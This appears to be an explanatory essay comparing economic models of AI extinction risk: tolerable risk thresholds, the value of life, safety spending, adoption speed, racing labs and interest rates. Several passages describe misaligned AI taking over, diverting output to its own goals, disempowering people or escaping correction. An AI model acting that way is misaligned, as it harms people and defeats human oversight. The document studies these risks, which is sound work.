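An AI system's percentage lead over a rival increases only if it grows faster than the rival. If both expand by 30% a year, a system that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. With the same head start, a leader that expands by 30% a year while its rival expands by 25% needs about 15 years to become twice as large. To become dominant within a few years, a system would have to grow much faster than its rivals, perhaps because it learned to improve itself by a method they could not copy.

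Many AIs would not necessarily be safer than one. In Pinter's model, putting more companies' agents under a common controller can increase or reduce diversion. The controller takes into account that diversion lowers the wages its companies pay, which is a reason to divert more, but also makes a general loss more likely, which is a reason to divert less. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AI systems that people help to restore after shocks. As the population grows, each system can expect less help and so benefits less from being aligned. Growth in the number of systems can therefore be enough to eliminate alignment.

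Growiec and Prettner also think that a lasting balance between several powerful AIs would be bad for people. If so, the assumption of a single AI affects their predictions about growth more than their view of the danger. Rival AIs might spend much of the economy's output defending themselves from one another, and the equations have no term for that.

### Which outcomes count as bad

Growiec and Prettner's calculations give permanent disempowerment the same value as extinction, zero, which is questionable if people lose power but still live well. With a relative risk aversion of 2, people whose consumption an AI kept at ten times subsistence would have at least 90% of the wellbeing of people in the best possible future. Most readers would probably choose a value between zero and that figure, because control over one's own future matters too. The utility function includes only consumption,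 so it cannot show how much that control is worth.

Growiec and Prettner also exclude fates worse than death by assuming that consumption never falls below subsistence. At half of subsistence, the same utility function would give −1, below the zero that represents extinction. If a misaligned AI kept people alive in misery, the loss would be larger than any in their calculations.

Their welfare measure also ignores how the AI divides consumption among people. Suppose it can give two people 99 units and 1 unit, or 40 units each. An AI that maximises total consumption chooses the first, and one that cares only about the worse-off person chooses the second. An AI that adds up wellbeing over everyone who exists might prefer to create a huge population whose lives are barely worth living. Each of these goals has serious defenders among philosophers, so even an AI that cares about people will have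 goals that many people reject. Growiec and Prettner conclude that bad outcomes for many people are plausible even if the AI is aligned in principle.

Catalini and colleagues raise the further question of whether the AI's own consumption has any value. They add the leak X to the planner's objective with a weight λ:

W = ∫ e^(−rt) · [U(C) + λV(X)] dt.

If λ is 0, the AI is a parasite, and everything it takes from people is a loss. If λ is 1, it is a successor to humanity, and a future without people could be as good as one with them. The function V assumes that AI systems can benefit from what they consume, so paperclips that nobody enjoys would add nothing, whatever the value of λ.

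## How much extinction risk faster growth would justify

A dangerous AI might also make people much richer, and a planner would then have to decide how much danger to accept. In a thought experiment, Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year if each year of use carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. The society can switch the AI off at any time and keep the level of consumption it has reached. Jones chose the 10% to be deliberately optimistic about AI, and he says he made up the 1%.

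### When to switch the AI off

To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If the society runs the AI for T years, it survives with probability e^(−mT), where m is the yearly hazard. The survivors then consume c = c₀e^(gT) for ever, where c₀ is consumption today and g is the growth rate. Expected wellbeing is

e^(−mT) × u(c) / ρ.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by the fraction g. This adds g × c × u′(c) to yearly wellbeing, where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. It also brings a probability m of losing all wellbeing, u(c). The society should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss:

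m × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), or u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / m.

The left side of the second equation, denoted v, is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The discount rate and population size drop out because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Economists estimate the value of life from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, they spend $10 million to save one life on average. Jones uses $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v, the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, is about 6 today.

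With growth g of 10% and a hazard m of 1%, g/m is 10. The society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough that v, the value of a year of life, equals ten years of consumption. How rich that is depends on relative risk aversion, θ. Jones adds a constant to the utility function and sets it so that v equals 6 today. If c is consumption relative to today's, v is 6 + ln c when θ is 1, 7c − 1 when θ is 2, and 6.5c² − 0.5 when θ is 3. Setting each equal to 10 and solving for c gives his results.

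| θ | Consumption when the AI stops, compared with today | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), the modeled society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With θ = 2, it stops using AI after less than five years, because the value of life rises in step with consumption while each extra dollar adds less utility.

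If the hazard is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/m falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should never switch the AI on, whichever of the three values θ takes. The break-even hazard is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones points out that any reasonable range of uncertainty about the danger includes both 1% and 2%. With logarithmic utility, the right choice could therefore be to run the AI for 40 years or never to switch it on.

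Faster growth does not change the answer much in the cautious case, where θ is 2. If the AI raised growth to 30% a year and the hazard stayed at 1%, the same rule would allow five years of use and a 5% risk of extinction in that case. When θ is 1, it would allow 80 years of use and a 55% risk.

### Infinite consumption

Jones's second model removes the option of stopping, so society either adopts the AI permanently or never adopts it. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. If humanity survives, consumption grows faster forever. Without AI, consumption still grows by 2% a year. Jones calculates the highest risk at which adoption is worthwhile. He also considers an immediate singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite, and an AI that halves the death rate from ordinary causes.

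| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At a θ of 2, replacing 10% growth with infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, because wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, people today have a wellbeing of 6, and no amount of consumption can lift it above 7. If they would otherwise stay at 6 forever, they should accept at most a one-in-seven (14%) risk of extinction to reach 7. But ordinary growth would give them half of that gain anyway, after discounting, which halves the acceptable risk to 7%.

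If θ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer values above 1. The cutoffs vary slightly between versions of his work. In his 2025 slides, which summarise the published article, the acceptable risk is "2% or less" when θ is 2 or 3.

### Longer lives

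Halving mortality raises the extinction risk the cautious planner would accept far more than infinite wealth does. Jones assumes that AI cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He said the size of the effect surprised him in an interview with Gilson (2024), *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*

Mortality works like an addition to the discount rate. In Jones's baseline the two add up to 2% a year, so if consumption stays constant, the future is worth 50 times one year's wellbeing. Halving mortality lowers the total to 1.5% and raises the value of the future to 67 times one year's wellbeing. A planner should therefore accept up to a 25% risk of extinction in exchange for halving mortality. This accounts for most of the 26 to 30% in the table, and higher consumption accounts for the rest. The ceiling does not limit the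 value of extra years of life, because a longer life and a lower risk of extinction both increase the number of years that people live.

The result depends on how the planner counts people. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a larger population. In his example without discounting, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. The population eventually doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a 50% risk of extinction. If the birth rate instead fell enough to keep the population the same, the total number of years lived would not change, and this planner would gain nothing from the longer lives. A planner who looks only at average wellbeing, as Growiec and Prettner's does, would not count the larger population as a benefit.

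Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues from the point of view of people alive now, who will all eventually die without some medical breakthrough. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. For example, if people have 40 years left on average and a successful AI would give them 400, building it would raise their life expectancy as long as its chance of killing them was below 90%. Bostrom's models also include discounting, progress in safety and diminishing returns to extra years, and he still concludes that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

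This reasoning gives no weight to people who would be born later. Bostrom says in a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set aside the impersonal view, which aims to minimise existential risk, and that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for hurrying abhorrent in present circumstances and notes that it shocked readers who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

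To make human extinction much less likely, AI would have to prevent asteroid impacts, nuclear wars or engineered pandemics. Curing cancer would do very little. Growiec and Prettner estimate that humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers, and that nuclear and biological weapons might reduce this by a factor of ten or a hundred. They think an AI without guaranteed alignment could reduce it to decades. If so, such an AI would add much more extinction risk than it could remove.

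### Growiec and Prettner's thresholds

Growiec and Prettner set up a similar gamble. If transformative AI takes over, it is misaligned with probability p and everyone dies at once. Otherwise it is aligned, and consumption grows rapidly for ever. Without a takeover, growth stays at 1.75% a year. The planner is indifferent when

p = 1 − W₀ / W_A,

where W₀ is the value of the future without a takeover and W_A its value under an aligned AI. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable probability is about 45% when θ is 1, 0.28% when θ is 1.5, and 0.001% when θ is 2. At a θ of 0.7, the planner accepts any probability below 100%, because the discounted value of the aligned future is infinite.

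One passage of the paper misstates the middle result as 0.0028%. The correct figure is 0.28%, which appears in the paper's later discussion and in its table as a probability of 0.0028.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate thresholds for later dangers, using their preferred θ of 1.5. If extinction were certain, the planner would accept the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away. This follows closely from the 0.28%, because at a discount rate of 3%, wellbeing 196 years from now has about 0.28% of the weight of wellbeing today. If an initially aligned AI might turn fatal after 50 years because nobody could correct its goals, the planner would accept a probability of up to about 1.2%. If the danger kept rising with consumption, the planner would tolerate only an effect too small for the paper's numerical method to measure.

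On these figures, a planner with ordinary risk aversion should reject transformative AI unless it is almost perfectly safe. Jones's cautious planner, with a θ of 2, also accepts little risk, but the 4.9% limit is thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's 0.001%. AI brings faster growth in Growiec and Prettner's model than in Jones's, which should have made their planner accept more risk.

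### The value of a year of life

Most of the gap comes from the number that stands for consumption today. In Growiec and Prettner's utility function, a consumption of 1 is bare subsistence and gives a wellbeing of zero. They describe the starting value, C₀, as today's consumption. For θ above 1, their formula gives

W = [1/ρ − C₀^(1−θ) / (ρ + (θ−1)g)] / (θ−1).

A starting value of about 47,000 reproduces the published thresholds. With θ = 1.5 and ρ = 3%, the part in square brackets is 33.214 at 1.75% growth and 33.308 at 30% growth. The second value is 0.28% larger, which matches the published threshold.

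The figure of 47,000 looks like a person's yearly consumption in dollars. If 1 is subsistence, it would mean that people today consume 47,000 times what they need to stay alive. When θ is 1.5, they would already have 99.5% of the highest possible wellbeing. The planner refuses the gamble because even unlimited wealth could raise their wellbeing by less than half a percent.

The same number implies a very high value of life. In this utility function, a year of life is worth (C₀^(θ−1) − 1)/(θ−1) years of consumption. At a θ of 1.5, that is about 430 years. With Jones's figures of $40,000 for yearly consumption and 40 remaining years, a life would be worth about $690 million, compared with the usual $10 million. At a θ of 2, a year of life is worth 47,000 years of consumption, and a life about $75 billion. At a θ of 1, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, not far from Jones's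 6.

The next table shows thresholds recalculated from Growiec and Prettner's formula. The second row uses consumption in thousands of dollars, which amounts to setting subsistence at $1,000 a year. The third row uses a separate C₀ for each θ, chosen so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's paper. These starting values are 403, 16 and 7.

| Starting point | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
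|---|---|---|---|
| C₀ = 47,000, which reproduces the published figures | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| C₀ = 47 | 68% | 9% | 1.2% |
| A year of life is worth six years of consumption | 59% | 16% | 8% |

At Growiec and Prettner's preferred θ, the acceptable probability of immediate extinction rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The earliest acceptable date for certain extinction moves from 196 to 63 years after the takeover. Greater risk aversion still makes the planner more cautious, but the claim that the planner would accept almost no risk no longer holds.

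The recalculated figures also agree with Jones's. With his value of life, his discount rate of 2%, ordinary growth of 2% and AI growth of 10%, Growiec and Prettner's model is the same as Jones's, and their formula gives 4.9% at a θ of 2, as in his table.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) values a person's remaining life at 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption for each of 40 remaining years. It treats this value as uncertain and lets it vary by 50% in either direction. At a θ of 1.5, that range gives extinction-risk thresholds between 14% and 31%. Even the lowest is about 50 times the published 0.28%.

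These values may all be unsuited to the question. They are estimated from people who face tiny risks to themselves, whereas a 16% chance of extinction is large and shared by everyone. Consumption may also be a poor guide to how good life would be. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that consumption, total utility and survival leave much of a good life after AGI unspecified. Still, a model that values a life at $690 million should explain why, because the published result depends on that number being so large.

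A threshold of 16% comes from comparing building the AI now with never building it, so it does not mean that society should accept a 16% risk. Jones notes that waiting may be better if the risk can still fall, and that calculations like his apply once the risk cannot fall further.

### Discounting and future generations

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a more patient planner accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their table supports this consistently only when wellbeing has no ceiling. With a ceiling, the highest risk the planner would accept can rise a little as the discount rate falls from 5% to 3%, but it is always lower at 0.2% than at 3%. With growth of 30%, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the highest acceptable risk from 45% to 88% when there is no ceiling (θ = 1), but lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08% when there is one (θ = 1.5).

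The difference comes from the ceiling on wellbeing. Without a ceiling, an AI that speeds up growth keeps adding to wellbeing forever, and a patient planner gives these distant gains more weight. If there is a ceiling, ordinary growth eventually brings people close to the same wellbeing, so the AI only gets them there sooner. That matters little to a patient planner, whereas extinction destroys the whole future. When a year of life is worth six years of consumption and θ is 1.5, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% reduces the threshold for acceptable extinction risk from 16% to 4%.

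Jones finds the same pattern when consumption is infinite. If AI does not reduce mortality and the planner stops discounting the future, the acceptable risk falls to zero. But if AI also halves mortality, less discounting raises the acceptable risk in the 2023 paper. When Jones lowers the combined rate of discounting and mortality to 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, the future with AI is worth about 11 times as much, and the planner accepts a risk of 91%. This extreme result depends on the population growth that comes with longer lives. In the 2025 slides, a planner with a θ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25% to halve mortality, even with a social discount rate of zero.

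The discount rate matters even more when extinction would come later. Suppose an aligned AI might cause extinction after 50 years, θ is 1.5, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Under Growiec and Prettner's formula, the planner would accept a 68% chance of extinction at a discount rate of 3%, but less than 5% at a rate of 0.2%. If wellbeing stays constant, the years after the first 50 make up 22% of the future's value at 3% and 90% at 0.2%. Most people alive today would be old or dead by then, so choosing the higher rate largely settles the question against people who are not yet born.

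### Whose aversion to risk

The models take their θ from studies of individuals and apply it to humanity. Jones notes that, as a result, his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies, because either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. He accepts that many people see these cases differently, and that taking their view could lower the cutoffs.

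The risk of individual death and the risk of extinction have very different effects over time. If 10% of people die every year and the survivors have enough children to replace them, the population can last indefinitely. If there is a 10% chance every year that everyone dies, humanity has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Growiec and Prettner (2025) use this difference to argue that having children can at least partly offset the risk of individual death, whereas nothing offsets extinction. In their 2026 paper, they add that evolution should have favoured more caution about risks that strike everyone together.

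They suggest that any extra aversion to extinction would simply raise the discount rate, which they already vary. This is doubtful for a one-off gamble, because a planner who especially feared extinction could then accept a higher risk of it. At a θ of 1.5, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% increases the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 0.22% to 0.28%.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the blogger harsimony (2024), includes this fear in another way, by making the planner risk-averse about the number of people as well as about their consumption. In Jones's original version, the planner accepts an extinction risk of about 30%. If AI also raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the figure is 52%. It drops to 36% if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of the population, and to 8% with stronger risk aversion. The 8% depends on harsimony's choice of population scale,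 much as Growiec and Prettner's results depend on the scale of consumption. But the exercise shows that a planner can accept large risks to individuals and still accept only a small risk of human extinction.

The risk a person would accept also depends on how much they already consume. In Jones's first model with a θ of 2, someone with half the average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would run the AI for about five years even at a hazard of 2% a year. Someone with twice the average consumption values a year of life at 13 years of their consumption and would refuse to run it at 1%. Jones concludes that people in poor countries might be more willing to accept the risk than people in rich ones. But extinction would affect everyone, so no choice could suit both groups.

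In practice, very few people may make the decision. Jones told Gilson that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner say the same of political leaders and the heads of AI companies, and add that competition could push even cautious ones to go ahead. They use a θ of 1 or less as a rough way to represent such decision-makers. In the recalculated table, lowering θ from 1.5 to 1 raises the acceptable risk from 16% to 59%, so a small group with an unusually high tolerance for risk could rationally accept a risk that most people would refuse.

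## How much to spend on reducing the risk, and how fast to adopt

These thresholds apply to a planner who can only accept or refuse the danger. Society could also pay for research that makes AI safer, or adopt AI slowly enough to learn about the dangers first.

### What a 1% risk is worth

American government agencies value a life at $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to a person. Jones compares this with American GDP per person, about $85,000, which makes it about 118% of a year's income. That would be a one-time payment, equivalent to about 6% of income a year if spread over the two decades in which the danger might strike.

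The sum counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to distant generations. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk, although he sees little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

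But $100,000 is what a person would pay to remove the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much risk each dollar removes.

### The optimal share of GDP

In Jones's model, society spends a share x of its income on safety for several years, and then the danger strikes once. The probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. The planner spends until one more dollar would cost as much wellbeing today as it saves in expected future life.

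In Jones's baseline, there is a 1% risk at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

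These figures, from the March 2025 version of the paper, are too high because of a units error. One period in the model lasts ten years, but Jones enters the value of a life as 180 periods of consumption when it should be 180 years, or 18 periods. This makes the benefit of safety spending look ten times as large as it is. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The table applies his formula with and without the correction.

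| Assumptions | Yearly spending, Jones's formula | Yearly spending, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| The planner also counts one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 40% | 15.8% |

With the correction, the optimal amount to spend would also be zero in most of the 10 million simulations. Jones's 15.8% is correct if the risk is 10%. A risk of 10% is not outlandish, since he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But those estimates do not refer only to the next ten years.

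Jones also gives a quicker estimate, which the correction affects less. It assumes that spending 1% more on safety always lowers the risk by 0.01%. Multiplying 0.01 by a 1% risk and by 180 years of consumption gives 1.8% of a year's GDP. Spread over ten years, this is about 0.2% of GDP a year, or more than $50 billion for the United States. The two methods give different results because the quick estimate assumes that the first dollars do by far the most good, whereas in the full model the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the hundredth billion.

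### Paying every year for ever

Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption people would permanently give up to replace a risky AI with one that is certain to be safe. They report results only for logarithmic utility (θ = 1), which they regard as conservative. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, people would give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They would give up 25% to avoid a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk of extinction after 50 years. With slower growth and a less patient planner, the figure for these small risks falls to as low as 12%.

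Giving up 87.5% of consumption is less harsh than it sounds, because consumption grows by 30% a year and would return to today's level in about seven years.

The high starting value for consumption matters less here than it did for the tolerated level of risk. With logarithmic utility, the share that people would pay to avoid an immediate risk p is

1 − e^(−pB), where B = v + g/ρ.

As before, v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner's v is about 10.8, so B is about 20.8 with growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%. With Jones's v of 6, the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a 10% risk falls only from 87.5% to 80%.

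The two papers' estimates of what safety is worth are similar. By the same formula, with a v of 6 and growth of 1.75%, people would pay 6.4% of consumption a year to avoid a 1% risk. Jones's value for the same risk is a single payment of 1.8 years of consumption, which equals 5.4% a year forever at an interest rate of 3%. If growth were 30%, the 6.4% would rise to about 15%, because people would stand to lose a richer future.

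Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but they calculate only how much people would pay for complete safety. They don't account for how much the spending would reduce the risk. If no amount of spending can achieve complete safety, the right amount to spend could be far lower.

### What the world spends now

Growiec and Prettner rely on old figures for actual spending, with about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020 and about 400 people working on alignment in 2022. Philanthropic funding has grown a great deal since then. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, lists about $550 million in grants for 2025, of which $400 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders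 give to one another. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, uses a stricter definition of AI safety and puts the 2025 total at $220 million.

Neither total includes spending by governments or the AI companies' own safety teams, so actual spending is higher by an unknown amount. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is about 170 times the philanthropic total expected for 2026. The corrected quick estimate of 0.2% of GDP is about 30 times that total.

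It is harder to say whether spending more would be worthwhile. Valuing the lives of about 340 million Americans at $10 million each gives a total of $3.4 quadrillion, so another $1 billion of safety research is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. In Jones's baseline, the first billion falls short because it lowers the risk by only about one in 8 million. No experiment could distinguish between these two reductions. The first billion would be worthwhile in Jones's baseline if the planner also counted people in other countries, who would die too, at even a fifth of the American value per life.

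A small field may also be unable to use a sudden increase in funding. In PierreChuzeville's scenario, donors want to give $6.8 billion a year by 2028, but researchers and organisations can put only $920 million of it to good use, and the field takes until 2033 to catch up. The scenario rests on guesses about donors' wealth, but training researchers does take years. A government that expected to need a large safety effort in the 2030s would have reason to start paying for it earlier.

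Reducing the risk takes computing power as well as money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger AI. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Reductions of that size would be worth enormous sums, but they depend on Gan's assumptions about how safety research reduces danger, an effect nobody has measured.

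### When slower adoption is better

Waiting is another way to reduce risk, and it can be worthwhile even without any safety research. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. The paper's example is schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

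Society starts out believing there is a 20% chance that such a disaster is coming. If it is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so each year without one lowers that probability, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch once the extra output exceeds the expected yearly loss, which is the yearly chance of disaster times the 50% chance of being stuck times the loss from being stuck. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

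If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Under the paper's assumptions, a sector in which a disaster would cause damage worth three times its output should switch after about 35 years in the slower-growth case and 48 in the faster one. The switch comes later with faster growth because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so losses grow faster in a sector that cannot stop using it. Delay also sacrifices less of the benefit, because most of it lies far in the future anyway.

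The size of this effect depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, so losses that grow at 3.8% shrink by only 0.2% a year in present value. A permanent loss is then worth 500 times the first year's loss, compared with about 71 times when growth is 2.6%. The model stops working if growth reaches the discount rate, so it cannot describe growth of 10% or 30%. It also assumes that sectors which have not adopted the technology escape the damage, which is reasonable for chatbots in schools but not for a technology that could cause extinction.

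The result reverses if the damage is small enough that a sector would still produce more than it destroys after a disaster. Faster growth is then a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can also become optimal if regulation can prevent misuse. In their model, society learns about dangers at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people instead learn mainly through use, a planner would want some sectors to experiment early.

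Private firms adopt too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one simulation, a firm counts only the square root of the social damage, so it treats damage worth four times output as if it were worth twice output. With growth of 2.6%, such a firm would switch after about 29 years, whereas the planner would wait about 40. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might be among the first to switch because it profits from AI-written disinformation, even though the disinformation does great harm to democracy.

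A tax on using the technology could correct this if the government set a separate rate for each sector. A single rate would delay adoption but could not change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm and letting the others choose whether to adopt it. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability is limited, however, because nobody could sue after human extinction and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

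### If rivals keep racing

A single country or company controls only part of the world's AI, unlike the planner in these calculations. Jones described the problem to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory reasons that slowing down would not prevent a disaster, and that it might be more careful than its rivals if it stayed ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalizes a similar argument. A catastrophe that kills everyone is equally bad for the winner and the loser of the race, so the only difference between winning and losing is the prize for being first.

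That argument assumes that one competitor's restraint does not make the catastrophe less likely. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop this assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high enough, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm holds back out of self-interest.

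The danger may have to be very high before both firms gain by holding back. Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and that safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. Slowing down to match safety knowledge would halve profit growth to 10%. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the firms are better off holding back together only if racing carries a danger equivalent to a disaster risk of at least 10% a year. Below that, they would race even if they could coordinate perfectly. The firms in this model care only about profits, and owners who also valued their own lives would hold back at a lower risk.

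Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a stronger AI in private and gain a large lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, inspections that reveal each side's progress would be worth paying for even if they did nothing else for safety.

The race objection is stronger against delay than against research. A country that pauses gives its rivals time to overtake it, but if it funds a better way to align AI and publishes the method, rivals can adopt it too. They have a selfish reason to do so if the method is cheap and does not slow them down. In Jones's model, uncooperative rivals lower φ, the share of the risk that money can remove. If American companies cause half of the danger and foreign companies ignore American safety research, φ cannot exceed 0.5, however much the United States spends.

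Jones suggests taxing the chips that AI runs on and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would make companies pay for some of the danger they impose on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates that danger from impatience and competition with rivals, which also lead companies to race. A tax that matched only the danger would not remove the competition, and if only one country levied it, companies could move their computers abroad.

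## Why growth and extinction risk should both raise real interest rates

A planner weighs wellbeing today against wellbeing in a future that may be much richer or may never come. Savers make a similar choice when they decide whether to spend a dollar or lend it. Their decisions help set interest rates, so long-term bond prices might reveal what investors expect from AI.

### How saving sets the interest rate

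Suppose a person gives up one unit of consumption and lends it for a year at a real interest rate r, meaning the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation. The loan costs u′(C₀) of wellbeing now, where C₀ is consumption today. A year later the lender gets back e^r units, each worth u′(C₁). These count for less because of the discount weight, e^(−ρ), and because there is only a probability of e^(−m) that anyone is alive to use them, where m is the yearly extinction hazard. If lending brought more wellbeing than it cost, people would lend more and the rate would fall. If it brought less, they would lend less and the rate would rise. The rate settles where the two are equal:

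u′(C₀) = e^r × e^(−ρ) × e^(−m) × u′(C₁).

With the planner's utility function, u′(C) is C^(−θ). If consumption grows at rate g, an extra unit next year is therefore worth e^(−θg) times as much as one today. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

r = ρ + θg + m.

Lenders demand a higher real interest rate if they are impatient, expect to be richer when they are repaid, or may not live to spend the money. Economists call the equation that includes only the first two factors the Ramsey rule.

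Nobody knows future growth for certain, and uncertainty lowers the rate. If growth is normally distributed around g with a standard deviation of s, the equation becomes

r = ρ + θg + m − ½θ²s².

An extra dollar is worth more in a bad year than in a good one, so people who are unsure of the future save more, which lowers the real interest rate. In ordinary times the effect is tiny. If growth has a standard deviation of 2% and θ is 1, the rate falls by 0.02 percentage points, but it falls by 8 points if the standard deviation is 20% and θ is 2. If AI doubled expected growth from 2% to 4% but also raised its standard deviation to 20%, the real rate would fall from about 5% to 1%, assuming a discount rate of 1% and a θ of 2.

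A growth explosion would also raise interest rates by increasing demand for loans. Machines would earn back their cost quickly, so companies would want to borrow even at rates far above today's to buy more of them.

### The same rate from opposite futures

The table uses a discount rate of 1% and a θ of 1, and leaves out uncertainty. The last column shows the price of a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in ten years.

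| Growth of consumption | Extinction hazard per year | Real interest rate | Price of the bond today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 3% | $74 |
| 12% | 0 | 13% | $27 |
| 2% | 10% | 13% | $27 |

In the second row, people expect to be more than three times as rich in ten years, so another $100 would be worth little to them. In the third row, they have only a 37% chance of being alive to collect it. The bond has the same price in both cases, so we cannot tell from its price which of the two futures investors expect.

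For any acceleration in growth, there is a hazard that raises the rate by the same amount. If θ is 2, for example, growth of 12% gives a rate of 25%, and so does growth of 2% with a hazard of 20%.

An AI catastrophe that people survived would lower interest rates. The growth in the equation is growth of human consumption, so output that a misaligned AI uses for its own goals does not count. If human consumption fell by 5% each year, the first set of assumptions would give a real rate of −4%, even if the economy as a whole were booming. The risk of such a disaster also lowers rates. A 1% yearly risk of extinction raises the rate by one point, but a 1% yearly risk that consumption halves lowers it by about one point if θ is 1 and by about three points if θ is 2, provided that bonds still pay out. The rate falls because savings would be especially valuable after such a disaster.

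### From AI timelines to bond yields
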